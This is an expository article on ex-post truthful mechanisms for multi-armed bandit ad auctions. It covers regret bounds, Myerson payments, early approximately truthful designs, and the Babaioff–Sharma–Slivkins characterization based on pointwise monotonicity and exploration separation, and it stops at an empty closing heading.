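# Ex-post truthful mechanisms for multi-armed bandits

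## The problem: selling clicks when click rates are unknown

A multi-armed bandit mechanism is an auction in which the seller has to learn during the sale which buyer is best to serve. The standard example is web advertising. Several advertisers compete for a single ad space on a website, and they pay only when a user clicks their ad. The best ad for the space depends on how much a click is worth to the advertiser and how often users click the ad. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to them but may lie about it. The click rates are unknown to everyone at the start, and the only way to learn them is to show the ads and count the clicks.

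This is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to write rules for participants who pursue their own interests. A mechanism is truthful if each participant does best by reporting their private information honestly. It is ex-post truthful if honesty is still best whatever the clicks turn out to be. Ex-post truthfulness is the most demanding of the several versions researchers have studied.

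In sponsored search, the sale of ads next to search results, advertisers usually pay per click. According to *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2013), this lowers their risk, since an advertiser who pays for every appearance of an ad loses money if nobody clicks. The risk passes to the website, which then needs to know the click rates. Most research on these auctions assumed the rates were known. In *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) objected that advertisers have a stake in how the website learns the rates and will bid accordingly. They proposed a simple model in which the learning is part of the auction.

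### The model

There is one ad slot, and there are n advertisers with one ad each. The sale lasts T rounds, and a round is one user's visit. Advertiser i gets a value v_i from each click, and only advertiser i knows this number. Before the first round every advertiser submits a single bid b_i, which may differ from v_i. In each round the auctioneer shows one ad and sees whether the user clicks it. After round T the auctioneer sends out the bills. If advertiser i has received C_i clicks and owes P_i, the advertiser's utility is

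v_i · C_i − P_i.

A mechanism in this setting has an allocation rule, which determines from the bids and past clicks which ad to show in each round, and a payment rule, which determines what each advertiser owes.

Real ad auctions have several slots, information about the user, and bids that change from day to day. Babaioff and colleagues left these out to find the limits that truthfulness imposes, which are easiest to see in a simple setting. Billing at the end makes the auctioneer's task easier, because payments can then depend on the clicks of all T rounds. A truthful mechanism that is impossible under this arrangement is therefore also impossible for an auctioneer who must charge after every round.

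The click table, which research papers call the click realization, has a row for each of the n ads and a column for each of the T rounds. The entry in row i and column t is 1 if the user in round t would click ad i on seeing it, and 0 if not. The auctioneer sees exactly T of the n · T entries, because each round reveals only the entry of the ad on display. With three ads and 1,000 rounds, 2,000 of the 3,000 entries are never revealed. Neither the allocation rule nor the payment rule can use a hidden entry.

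In the usual version of the model, each entry in row i of the table is an independent coin flip that comes up 1 with probability μ_i, the click-through rate of ad i. The click-through rates stay the same for the whole sale, and the auctioneer has no prior information about them.

### Welfare and regret

The auctioneer in this model aims to maximize social welfare, the sum of what all the parties gain, including the auctioneer. Payments cancel out of this sum because the auctioneer receives what the advertisers pay, so welfare equals the total value of the clicks, the sum of v_i · C_i over all advertisers. Babaioff and colleagues justify maximizing welfare rather than revenue by pointing out that advertising platforms compete for customers, and a platform that leaves its advertisers better off attracts more of them.

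Because payments cancel, the allocation rule alone determines welfare. The payment rule matters only through its effect on the bids.

The best ad is the one with the highest value times click-through rate. Suppose a click on ad A is worth 2 and users click it 5% of the time, while a click on ad B is worth 1 and users click it 6% of the time. A showing of A is worth 0.10 on average and a showing of B is worth 0.06, so A is the better choice even though B gets more clicks. An auctioneer who knew the rates would show A in every round. Regret is the expected welfare that a mechanism loses by comparison with this ideal:

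R(T) = T · max_i (v_i μ_i) − E[ Σ_t v_i(t) μ_i(t) ],

where i(t) stands for the ad on display in round t. If the allocation rule shows B in 1,000 of the rounds, the regret is 1,000 × 0.04 = 40.

### Learning the click rates when bids are honest

Even if every advertiser bids honestly, the auctioneer faces a well-known problem in statistics and machine learning, the multi-armed bandit problem. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the name to a gambler who faces several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out at different rates. In the auction, the ads are the machines. The auctioneer must choose between showing an ad that has done well so far, which earns value now (exploitation), and showing one with a short record, which yields information that may be worth more later (exploration). Early records can be misleading, because an ad with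 a true click rate of 5% has about a 60% chance of getting no clicks in ten showings, and an auctioneer who dropped it at that point might have dropped the best ad.

One policy is to test every ad equally often for a fixed period, then show the ad with the most clicks for the remaining rounds. Slivkins proves that with a well-chosen test period, the regret of this policy grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. The policy wastes rounds because it keeps testing ads long after their click records are clearly poor.

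Policies that adjust their testing to the results do better, and the best known is UCB1. It belongs to a family of upper confidence bound algorithms that, as Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, recount, Lai and Robbins proposed in 1985 and Auer and colleagues, among others, later made popular. For each ad the algorithm computes a score,

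average reward so far + √(2 log T / m),

where m is the number of times the ad has appeared, and it shows the ad with the highest score. The second term is the confidence radius. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true mean, the chance that the average of m independent rewards is off by more than the radius is at most 2/T⁴, which is negligible. The score is therefore almost certainly at least as high as the ad's true average reward. In a sale of a million rounds the radius is about 0.53 after 100 showings and about 0.05 after 10,000. An ad can have a high score because it has done well or because it has hardly appeared, and both are good reasons to show it.

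To include bids in the reward, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, count a click on ad i as a reward of b_i / b_max, where b_max is the highest bid the auction allows. An ad's average reward then estimates its bid times its click-through rate, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

A short argument shows why UCB1 loses little. Take an ad whose true average reward falls short of the best ad's by Δ, and suppose UCB1 shows it anyway. Its score must then be at least as high as the best ad's score, which in turn is at least as high as the best ad's true reward. But the inferior ad's score exceeds its own true reward by at most two radii, one for the error in the average and one for the radius in the score itself. So Δ is at most two radii, and solving for m gives

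m ≤ 8 log T / Δ².

With a shortfall of 0.1 and a million rounds, UCB1 shows the inferior ad at most about 11,000 times and loses at most about 1,100 in value. In general, over T rounds, an inferior ad with shortfall Δ reduces total value by an amount on the order of (log T)/Δ. If the best ad leads the second-best by δ, every other ad has a shortfall of at least δ, so total regret across n ads is at most on the order of (n/δ) log T.

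This bound is uninformative when the gap is small. For a gap of 0.01 it allows 1.1 million showings, which is more than the number of rounds. Slivkins therefore chooses a cut-off ε. Showing ads within ε of the best loses at most ε per round, or εT in total, and showing each of the other ads loses on the order of (log T)/ε over all rounds. The combined loss, εT + (n/ε) log T, is smallest when the two terms are about equal, which makes it of order √(nT log T) whatever the click rates are.

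The logarithm under the root is an artefact of UCB1. Praharaj and Khamaru describe a variant, MOSS, that gives a smaller bonus to ads with a long record and reduces the worst-case regret to order √(nT). No algorithm can improve on that order. According to *A minimax and asymptotically optimal algorithm for stochastic bandits* (2017), the hardest case for a sale of T rounds is when the best ad leads by a gap of order √(n/T). To detect a lead that small, the auctioneer has to show each ad on the order of T/n times, which uses up the whole sale. A loss of order √(n/T) in each of T rounds adds up to regret of order √(nT).

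These two rates, √(nT) in the worst case and (n/δ) log T when the gap is δ, are the benchmark for every mechanism that follows. In both cases the loss per round shrinks towards zero as the sale gets longer.

### Making honesty the best bid

The auctioneer cannot assume that advertisers will bid honestly. If advertisers paid their own bid for every click, one who bid their true value would gain nothing, since each click would cost exactly what it was worth. A lower bid might bring fewer clicks, but each would earn a profit. Once advertisers lower their bids by different amounts, the allocation rule learns the wrong values for the ads, and a low-regret algorithm no longer guarantees high welfare.

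Advertiser i's private information is a single number, v_i, and for such single-parameter auctions it is known exactly which allocation rules can be made truthful. Roger Myerson characterized them in 1981 for the sale of a single item, and in 2001 Archer and Tardos extended the result to a much wider class of problems in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*. Their main example was a set of machines with private running costs, where a machine that reports a higher cost must not get more work. In an ad auction the direction reverses, so an advertiser who bids more must not get fewer clicks.

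Fix the click table and the other advertisers' bids, and let C_i(x) be the number of clicks that advertiser i would receive by bidding x. Some payment rule makes honest bidding optimal if and only if C_i is monotone, meaning that a higher bid never brings fewer clicks. Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, give a short proof that monotonicity is necessary. Take two possible values x < y and write P_i(x) for the payment that goes with a bid of x. An advertiser with value x must not gain by bidding y, and an advertiser with value y must not gain by bidding x:

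x · C_i(x) − P_i(x) ≥ x · C_i(y) − P_i(y)

y · C_i(y) − P_i(y) ≥ y · C_i(x) − P_i(x).

Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves (y − x)(C_i(y) − C_i(x)) ≥ 0. Since y is larger than x, C_i(y) cannot be smaller than C_i(x).

When C_i is monotone, the payment that makes honesty optimal is

P_i(b_i) = b_i · C_i(b_i) − ∫₀^{b_i} C_i(x) dx.

The advertiser pays the full bid for every click and gets back the area under the click curve up to that bid. One could add a constant that does not depend on b_i. Setting it to zero ensures that an advertiser without clicks pays nothing, an honest advertiser never loses money, and the auctioneer never pays an advertiser.

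Suppose an advertiser would receive no clicks with a bid below 1, 40 clicks with a bid from 1 up to 2, and 100 clicks with a bid of 2 or more. If the advertiser bids 3, its 100 clicks would come to 300 at the full bid. The area under the click curve is 0 between 0 and 1, 40 between 1 and 2, and 100 between 2 and 3, for a total of 140. The payment is therefore 300 − 140 = 160.

The 160 is also the total price of 40 clicks at 1 each and 60 clicks at 2 each. In general, the advertiser buys each additional click at the lowest bid that would have won it. *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design*, a set of Brown University lecture notes, writes this payment as the integral of z dC_i(z). The table below shows the result for an advertiser whose clicks are worth 3 each and for one whose clicks are worth 1.50 each.

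| Bid | Clicks | Payment | Utility if a click is worth 3 | Utility if a click is worth 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from 1 up to 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 or more | 100 | 160 | 140 | −10 |

Both advertisers do best by bidding honestly. If the first bid too low, it would give up 60 extra clicks that are each worth 3 and cost 2. If the second bid too high, it would buy those same 60 clicks at a loss of 0.50 each.

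The steps in the example also show why no other prices would work. Two bids that bring the same number of clicks must cost the same, or the advertiser would always choose the cheaper one. At the step from 40 clicks to 100, an advertiser whose value per click is just under 2 must prefer to stay below the step, and one whose value is just over 2 must prefer to go above it. Both are possible only if the 60 extra clicks cost 2 each. Apt and Heering make this reasoning rigorous. They found that the earlier proofs of uniqueness relied on calculus that fails when a curve jumps, and click counts can change only in jumps because they are whole numbers. Their elementary proof covers such curves, so the result holds for ad auctions.

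If the auctioneer knew the click-through rates, the formula would be easy to apply. In the example of ads A and B, if B's advertiser bids 1, a showing of B is worth 0.06, and A wins whenever its bid exceeds 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.20. Below 1.20 A gets no clicks, and above it A gets all the clicks in its row of the table, so A's advertiser pays 1.20 for each click received. This calculation uses only clicks that the auctioneer has seen.

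An allocation rule that learns has click curves with intermediate steps. With a somewhat lower bid, an ad can lose some of its showings, so the auctioneer sees different clicks and may make different choices later. To compute the payment of 160, the auctioneer has to know that a bid between 1 and 2 would have brought exactly 40 clicks. But the advertiser bid 3, the sale ran only once, and some of the clicks that determine the outcome at the lower bid may be among the hidden entries of the table.

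## From approximate truthfulness to truthfulness for every click, 2007–2009

The first researchers to combine bandit learning with an auction charged simpler prices instead of the exact payment in Myerson's formula, and argued that these prices left advertisers with little or no reason to lie.

### The first designs

In *An Incentive-Compatible Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism*, Gonen and Pavlov (2007) proposed an auction that finds the best ads by elimination. In the version with one slot, every advertiser submits a bid, and the auctioneer shows all the ads in turn, sweep after sweep. After each sweep the auctioneer computes a score for each ad, its bid times its click rate so far. An ad drops out when its score trails the leader's by 2γ or more, where

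γ = √( log(c n l² / δ) / l ).

Here l is the number of sweeps so far, n is the number of advertisers, c is a constant, and δ sets the risk of error the auctioneer accepts. The margin shrinks as evidence accumulates, and the last surviving ad gets all the remaining rounds. For each click, its advertiser pays the second-highest score divided by the ad's click rate, which is the lowest bid that would keep the ad in first place.

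Gonen and Pavlov claimed that this auction is truthful with high probability, and truthful on average for risk-neutral advertisers, who care only about their average profit. They acknowledged that an advertiser can sometimes gain by lying. If an ad gets few clicks early on by chance, the auctioneer underestimates its click rate, and a higher bid would raise its score to the proper level. They argued that the auctioneer can make such errors as rare as it likes.

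Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, state that Gonen and Pavlov's auction is not truthful even with a single slot. Babaioff and colleagues (2009) also found that it lacks the claimed properties, and they report that Gonen and Pavlov confirmed this to them.

An advertiser can profit from lying even without bad luck. Suppose a click is worth 0.5 to an advertiser whose ad has a click-through rate of 40%, which gives a score of about 0.2, and the only rival has a score of 0.1. If the advertiser bids honestly, the rival leaves the rotation once 2γ has shrunk to 0.1. If the advertiser bids 1 instead, its score rises to 0.4 and the gap to 0.3. Since γ shrinks roughly like 1/√l, the rival now leaves after about a ninth as many sweeps. The advertiser takes over the rival's remaining rounds and pays 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 per click, half of what the click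 is worth. Under Myerson's rule those extra clicks would cost between 0.5 and 1 each, because only a bid above 0.5 wins them, so the advertiser would not want them. The proof in the 2007 paper accounts for how a lie changes the liar's own exit from the rotation, but not for how it speeds up a rival's.

Devanur and Kakade explain that a different price could not have made the design truthful, because the only pricing that would make its allocation rule truthful depends on clicks that the auctioneer never observes. In *Adaptive incentive-compatible sponsored search auction* (January 2009), Gonen and Pavlov still described their auction as truthful with high probability.

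*Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising* (Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra, 2008) gives a weaker guarantee, for auctions in which advertisers pay only when a user does something useful, such as buying a product. This makes fraud more expensive, since a fake purchase costs more than a fake click. But only the advertiser sees the purchase, so the auctioneer has to rely on what the advertiser reports after each showing. The auctioneer can estimate from these reports how much a showing is worth to each advertiser, so advertisers don't need to bid.

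In round t the auctioneer gives the slot to a random advertiser for free with probability η(t). Otherwise the advertiser with the highest estimated value gets it. If the winner pays the second-highest estimate, it may pay more than the showing turned out to be worth. If the auctioneer waives the payment whenever the reported value is low, advertisers will report low values. Nazerzadeh and colleagues instead have the auctioneer recalculate past charges each time an advertiser wins a paid round. The auctioneer works out what the advertiser's earlier wins should have cost, using the latest estimates of the rivals' values, and charges the difference between that total and what the advertiser has already paid. The cost of each earlier win is capped at the advertiser's own estimated value at the time.

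Honesty is then optimal only in the limit. If all other advertisers are honest, the most that an advertiser can gain by lying, as a share of its honest profit, goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof compares two quantities. Errors in the estimates limit what a liar can gain, and the free rounds guarantee an honest advertiser a profit. When values are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the theorem holds for

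η(t) = min{1, n t^(−ε) ln^(1+ε) t}, with ε at most 1/3.

The choice ε = 1/3 gives away the fewest rounds. The possible gain from lying is then at most of order T^(2/3), and the honest profit is at least of order T^(2/3) ln^(4/3) T. The ratio of these bounds shrinks very slowly. Apart from a constant, it is 1/33 after a million rounds and 1/57 after a billion, and the gain itself may keep growing. With two advertisers, this choice still gives away about two thirds of the rounds around the millionth and 11% around the billionth.

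Free rounds also tempt advertisers to join under several names to collect more of them, as Nazerzadeh and colleagues point out. They suggest charging per click when an advertiser lacks a reliable history.

### Is a small gain from lying harmless?

Gonen and Pavlov (2007), in *An adaptive sponsored search mechanism δ-gain truthful in valuation, time, and budget*, studied advertisers who have budgets and who arrive and leave during the sale. They report that exact truthfulness is impossible in this setting, so they aim for approximate truthfulness, capping the amount anyone can gain by lying at δ. They argue that if δ is small enough, advertisers will tell the truth by default because working out how to lie takes effort.

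Babaioff and colleagues objected that even a small gain gives an advertiser a reason to lie, and that the lie may be large. Honest bidding is then not a Nash equilibrium, because an advertiser can do better by changing only its own bid. Each advertiser has reason to suspect that others are lying, which may make its own lie more profitable. The outcome becomes hard to predict and may be far from the best one.

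This objection applies directly to the theorem of Nazerzadeh and colleagues, which limits what an advertiser can gain by lying only if all the others are honest. A mechanism in which honesty is best whatever the others bid does not have this weakness.

Babaioff and colleagues concede that approximate guarantees are enough where it is reasonable to assume that people lie only for a significant gain. Whether that is reasonable depends on the advertiser. A shop that buys a few hundred clicks a month may well not bother to look for an extra 1%, but a company that bids on thousands of keywords with automated software can easily test small deviations, and 1% may be a lot of money to it.

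### Honest on average and honest for every click

Babaioff and colleagues asked for exact ex-post truthfulness. A mechanism can also fall short of this by being truthful only on average over clicks.

Suppose that a click is worth 1 to an advertiser, its ad has a click-through rate of 0.3, and the auctioneer knows this rate. Showing the best rival ad would be worth 0.2. The auctioneer can charge the winner 0.2 for the showing, or it can charge 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.667 for a click. The two prices bring the auctioneer the same revenue on average, but they leave the advertiser in different positions:

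| Price | Profit if the user clicks (30%) | Profit if not (70%) | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per showing | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.667 per click | 0.333 | 0 | 0.10 |

When the advertiser pays per showing, an honest bid is best on average, but in seven rounds out of ten it would have done better by bidding less and losing. When it pays per click, it never regrets an honest bid, because winning gains it 0.333 if the user clicks and costs nothing otherwise.

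Babaioff and colleagues list three advantages of the strict notion: advertisers need no beliefs about click rates, they need not be neutral towards the risk in clicks, and the rates may change over time. Suppose the advertiser believes that its click-through rate is only 0.1. It then expects to lose 0.1 on average from a showing priced at 0.2, so it bids low to avoid winning, but it still wants to win at 0.667 per click. An advertiser who dislikes risk may also turn down a 70% chance of losing 0.2, whereas the price per click carries no risk of a loss. If the rate falls from 0.3 to 0.1 during the sale, the price per showing becomes a bad deal but the price per click remains a good one.

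### The degrees of truthfulness

Chance can come from the clicks and also from the auctioneer, who may randomize, for example when choosing which ad to show. A 2010 paper by Babaioff and colleagues sorts the versions of truthfulness by which of these sources an advertiser has to average over.

Fix the other advertisers' bids, and let U_i(b_i; ρ, w) be the utility of advertiser i when it bids b_i, the click table is ρ and the coin flips come out as w. A mechanism is ex-post truthful if

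E_w[ U_i(v_i; ρ, w) ] ≥ E_w[ U_i(b_i; ρ, w) ]

for every click table ρ, every bid b_i and all bids of the others. The average runs over the coin flips only. The other degrees come from averaging over less or more:

| Degree | Honest bidding is best for every | On average over |
|---|---|---|
| Universally ex-post truthful | click table, outcome of the coin flips, and bids of the others | nothing |
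| Ex-post truthful | click table and bids of the others | coin flips |
| Stochastically truthful | set of click-through rates and bids of the others | coin flips and clicks |
| Bayesian truthful | advertiser and value, given a shared prior | coin flips, clicks, and whatever the prior covers |

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what people believe in advance. It may cover the other advertisers' bids, the click-through rates or both. Auctions for advertisers who receive new private information during the sale often rely on truthfulness in expectation over a prior.

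Each degree of truthfulness implies the next weaker one, since an inequality that holds in every case also holds on average. Ex-post truthfulness holds for any pattern of clicks, including one an adversary writes into the table before the sale starts. In a mechanism without coin flips, the first two degrees are the same.

Babaioff and colleagues require truthfulness for every possible outcome of the clicks, but only on average over the coin flips, because the mechanism controls its own coins. Clicks depend on users, whose behaviour the auctioneer can only model, and advertisers may have a different model. Ex-post truthfulness therefore still relies on advertisers being neutral towards the risk in the coin flips and trusting the auctioneer to toss the coins as announced.

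Devanur and Kakade define a different relaxation. An auction is truthful with error probability ε if the probability of a click table on which someone could gain by lying is at most ε. This limits how often lying is profitable, but not the size of the gain. Stochastic truthfulness instead allows a lie to be profitable on many click tables, provided that the losses on the others outweigh the gains.

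### Never losing and never being paid

A mechanism is individually rational if an honest advertiser does not lose money by taking part. Like truthfulness, this property can hold on average or ex-post. In the example, charging 0.2 per showing is individually rational on average but not ex-post, because the advertiser loses 0.2 whenever the user does not click. Charging per click is individually rational ex-post.

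The auctioneer similarly wants never to have to pay an advertiser, a property called no positive transfers. Suppose an ad is clicked in 30% of showings, and the auctioneer charges 1 per click and refunds 0.1 per showing. The advertiser still pays 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per showing on average, but in the 70% of showings without a click, the auctioneer pays the advertiser 0.1. The property therefore holds on average but fails ex-post. Such a refund would also attract advertisers whose ads nobody ever clicks.

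A mechanism can satisfy the three requirements to different degrees. Babaioff and colleagues argued in 2010 that individual rationality should hold universally ex-post, because someone promised no loss on average could still suffer a huge loss in a particular sale. Their mechanism meets that standard, but it is truthful only on average over its coin flips and occasionally pays an advertiser.

The vocabulary changed between the early papers. The 2009 paper by Babaioff and colleagues uses "weakly truthful" for what the 2010 paper calls "ex-post truthful", a demanding property despite the older name. The 2009 term "truthful in expectation" became "stochastically truthful". Devanur and Kakade call an auction "always truthful" if it is truthful on every click table. Some papers call a truthful mechanism "normalized" if nobody loses money or is paid.

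### Does the strict notion ask too much?

Devanur and Kakade call their own requirement "quite strong", and there are reasons to think a weaker one might be enough. In the basic model an advertiser bids once, before any clicks occur, so it cannot change a bid it later regrets. Under stochastic truthfulness, the advertiser also does not have to guess its own click-through rate, because truthful bidding must be best for every set of rates. It only has to accept that clicks are independent coin flips with constant rates, and to care about its average profit.

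Whether an advertiser can reasonably care only about the average depends on the number of showings. At 0.2 per showing and a click-through rate of 0.3, an advertiser with ten showings has about a 15% chance of losing money. With 10,000 showings, it expects a profit of 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 46, so the chance of a loss is negligible. For a large advertiser, random variation in clicks is therefore a weak argument for the strict notion. The stronger argument is that click rates may drift, because a long sale does not average out drift.

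The strict notion also excludes some attractive allocation rules, such as UCB1, the standard bandit algorithm. Under UCB1, a higher bid brings more clicks on average but not on every click table, so no payment rule can make it ex-post truthful. Devanur and Kakade left open whether auctions could learn faster if they were truthful only on average over clicks, or if truthful bidding were only a Nash equilibrium.

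Babaioff and colleagues defend the strict notion partly as a starting point, arguing that researchers should learn what it permits before moving to weaker ones. In the example with one showing, the strict notion has no drawback, because the click rate of 0.3 that sets the price does not depend on the advertiser's bid. That changes once the auctioneer has to learn the rates during the sale.

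## Why the right payment cannot be computed, 2009

While the auctioneer is still learning click rates, it cannot observe some of the clicks that determine Myerson's payment. Babaioff and colleagues call this the informational obstacle, and it arises even in an auction with two ads and two rounds.

In round 1 the auctioneer shows the ad with the higher bid. If that is ad 1, the auctioneer shows it again in round 2. If it is ad 2, the auctioneer shows it again only if the user clicked it in round 1, and otherwise shows ad 1.

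This allocation rule is monotone for every click table. Advertiser 1 gets at most round 2 if it bids below its rival and both rounds if it bids above, so raising its bid never reduces its clicks. Advertiser 2 gets nothing if it bids below its rival, so raising its bid cannot reduce its clicks either. By Myerson's theorem, there is a payment that makes honest bidding optimal, provided the auctioneer can compute it.

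Suppose advertiser 1 bids 3, advertiser 2 bids 2, and ad 1 is shown to two users, who both click it. To compute advertiser 1's payment, the auctioneer multiplies its bid by its two clicks to get 6, then subtracts the area under the curve of ad 1's clicks as a function of its bid, from 0 to 3. At bids between 2 and 3, ad 1 gets both clicks. At bids below 2, ad 2 would have been shown in round 1, and ad 1's clicks would depend on how the first user reacted to ad 2, which the auctioneer did not observe.

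| Would the first user have clicked ad 2? | Ad 1's clicks at a bid below 2 | Ad 1's clicks at a bid from 2 to 3 | Area under the curve | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |
| Yes | 0 | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 |

In the first case, ad 1 would have won round 2 even with a bid of one cent, so its click in that round is free and its other click costs 2. In the second case, ad 1 needs a bid of at least 2 to get any clicks, so both clicks cost 2. We can't determine which case holds, because the first user saw ad 1 and nobody knows whether that user would have clicked on ad 2.

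A compromise price, such as 3 in both cases, doesn't help. If the first user would not have clicked ad 2, an advertiser whose clicks are worth 2.50 earns 5 − 3 = 2 by bidding honestly, but 2.50 by bidding below 2 and taking the free click. If the first user would have clicked ad 2, an advertiser whose clicks are worth 1.80 gets nothing by bidding honestly, but earns 3.60 − 3 = 0.60 by bidding above 2. Honest bidding is always best only if the charge is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

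An auctioneer who knew ad 2's click-through rate μ_2 could charge 2 + 2μ_2, the right payment on average over that user's reaction. Charging that amount would not be ex-post truthful, and the auctioneer has no estimate of μ_2 because it has never shown ad 2 in this sale.

Advertiser 2's payment is easy to compute. If ad 2 wins round 1, a bid below advertiser 1's would have brought it no clicks, so it pays advertiser 1's bid for each click. The difficulty affects only advertiser 1, because its high bid keeps the mechanism from observing the click that determines what a lower bid would have brought.

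### A higher bid must not lose a round

Myerson's condition concerns an advertiser's total number of clicks. When the auctioneer sees only the clicks of the ads it shows, a truthful mechanism must satisfy a stricter condition, pointwise monotonicity. A rule is pointwise monotone if an ad shown in a given round is still shown in that round when its advertiser bids more, whatever the click table and the other advertisers' bids.

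The following rule is monotone but not pointwise monotone. The higher bidder gets round 1. If the user clicks its ad, the other ad gets round 2, and if not, the higher bidder gets round 2 as well. The higher bidder therefore gets one click if the user in either round would click its ad. The lower bidder can get a click only in round 2, so raising a bid never reduces an ad's total clicks. But an ad can lose round 2 by raising its bid, because the higher bid may win it a click in round 1.

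Suppose again that the bids are 3 and 2, that the first user clicks ad 1, and that ad 2 therefore gets round 2. Suppose the auctioneer also somehow knows that the first user would have clicked ad 2. With a bid below 2, ad 1 would have had round 2 instead of round 1. If the second user would have clicked ad 1, the low bid would also have brought one click, and the right payment is 0. Otherwise, it is 2. The auctioneer cannot tell which payment is right because the second user saw ad 2.

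Babaioff and colleagues use the same idea to prove that every truthful mechanism with a deterministic rule must be pointwise monotone, apart from a technical exception for ties. Suppose ad i gets round t at some bid but loses it at a higher one. They remove all clicks after round t from the click table, which changes nothing up to that round. They then make two copies of the table that differ only in whether the user in round t would click ad i.

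At the higher bid the auctioneer shows a different ad in round t, so it sees the same clicks on both copies and has to charge the same amount. But the right payment depends on the area under ad i's click curve, and the two copies' curves differ only at bids that win round t, where one copy has an extra click. If a whole range of bids wins round t, the areas differ, so the right payments also differ and no payment rule can match both.

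### Rounds whose clicks matter later

Pointwise monotonicity is not sufficient. The rule in the opening example is pointwise monotone, since neither advertiser ever loses a round by bidding more. The hidden click in that example is on the rival's ad.

To find out when such a hidden click matters, Babaioff and colleagues change one entry of the click table. They turn a click on the ad shown in round t into a non-click, or the reverse, and run the rule again with the same bids. If a later round now shows a different ad, round t is influential. The later round is an influenced round, and the advertisers whose ads are shown there before and after the change are influenced advertisers. A round is influential for a click table if it is influential for at least one set of bids.

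An allocation rule is exploration-separated if bids never affect which ad is shown in an influential round. The rule in the example is not exploration-separated, because the bids determine which ad is shown in round 1. That round is influential because, if ad 2 is shown, whether it is clicked determines which ad is shown in round 2.

A small change fixes the rule. The auctioneer shows ad 2 in round 1 regardless of the bids and charges nothing for it. If the user doesn't click, ad 1 gets round 2 for free. If the user clicks, the higher bidder gets round 2 and pays the other's bid if its ad is clicked. With bids of 3 and 2, advertiser 1 owes either 0 or 2, and the auctioneer can tell which from the clicks it has seen. But ad 2 gets round 1 even if advertiser 1 bids a hundred times as much.

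Exploration-separated rules can still adapt to clicks. The auctioneer may give more test rounds to an ad with an unclear record, as long as it bases this decision on clicks from earlier test rounds and not on bids. But it cannot stop testing an ad early on account of a low bid. Gonen and Pavlov's elimination auction isn't exploration-separated, because it drops ads with low bids early. UCB1 isn't either, because bids affect its choice in every round.

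### The theorem for two advertisers

Babaioff and colleagues proved a theorem about auctions with two advertisers and a deterministic allocation rule that is non-degenerate and scale-free, two conditions explained below. Some payment rule makes such an allocation rule ex-post truthful and normalized if and only if the allocation rule is pointwise monotone and exploration-separated. Normalized means that no honest advertiser loses money and the auctioneer never pays anyone.

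The proof that truthfulness requires exploration separation supposes that a truthful rule lacks it and derives two different payments from the same observations.

1. For some click table there is an influential round t in which the choice of ad depends on the bids. If there are several such cases, take the one with the earliest influenced round, t′. Say that at bids b_1 and b_2 the auctioneer shows ad 2 in round t, and that changing ad 2's click there changes who gets round t′.
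2. At some other pair of bids, ad 1 gets round t. Multiply both of these bids by the factor that brings advertiser 2's bid back to b_2. Because the rule is scale-free, ad 1 still gets the round. So advertiser 1 can take round t from ad 2 by changing only its own bid, and by pointwise monotonicity the new bid, b_1⁺, must be higher than b_1.
3. Suppose that advertiser 1 bids b_1⁺. The auctioneer shows ad 1 in round t and doesn't learn whether the user would have clicked ad 2. Two click tables that differ only in this entry look the same to the auctioneer, so advertiser 1 must owe the same on both.
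4. Now compare advertiser 1's click curves on the two tables. Before round t′, the rule gives ad 1 the same rounds on both at every bid up to b_1⁺, since any earlier difference would have made an earlier influenced round. The proof is free to choose the clicks from round t′ onwards, so let the user in round t′ click ad 1 and let there be no clicks afterwards. The curves can then differ only by the one click in round t′.
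5. At the bid b_1, ad 1 gets round t′ on one table, say table A, and not on the other, table B. Could there be another bid x at which ad 1 gets round t′ on B but not on A? If x is below b_1, ad 1 would lose the round on B by raising its bid from x to b_1. If x is above b_1, it would lose the round on A by raising its bid from b_1 to x. Pointwise monotonicity rules out both, so the click curve on A is never below the one on B.
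6. Because the rule is non-degenerate, ad 1 has the extra click on A over a whole range of bids around b_1. The area under its curve is therefore larger on A, and the right payment is smaller. But the auctioneer has to charge the same on both tables, which is a contradiction.

In the opening example, t is round 1 and t′ is round 2. The extra click occurs at every bid between 0 and 2, so the areas differ by 2, as do the payments of 2 and 4.

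The other half of the theorem concerns rules that have both properties. To compute advertiser i's payment, the auctioneer simulates the sale at every bid x below the actual bid. By pointwise monotonicity, ad i gets no new rounds at a lower bid, so the auctioneer has already seen all of ad i's clicks that the simulation needs. In the rounds that ad i loses at the lower bid, the simulation shows another ad, whose click may be hidden. The auctioneer can make up that click, because it cannot change the number of clicks that the simulation gives ad i. If it could, the round would be influential, and the choice of ad there could not have depended on i's bid. But the choice did depend on i's bid, since ad i got the round at the actual bid and lost it at the lower one.

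The theorem describes which mechanisms are truthful, so it applies whatever the auctioneer wants to maximize, whether welfare, revenue or something else. Its restrictions also apply when advertisers' values change from round to round and they can submit a new bid each time, because constant values are a special case of that setting.

If the auctioneer could see the whole click table, monotonicity alone would be enough for truthful payments, and monotonicity is not very restrictive. In 2010 Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins found a deterministic rule that is monotone for every click table and learns as fast as the best bandit algorithms. The difficulty therefore comes from the clicks the auctioneer doesn't see.

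Babaioff and colleagues conjecture that the same obstacle affects a much wider class of mechanisms that interact with their environment. In 2013 they pointed to work by Shnayder and others on network routers, which schedule data packets for competing users. There the missing information is the packets' arrival times. A router may fail to observe some of them, and it has too little memory to store all the others.

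### What the assumptions do

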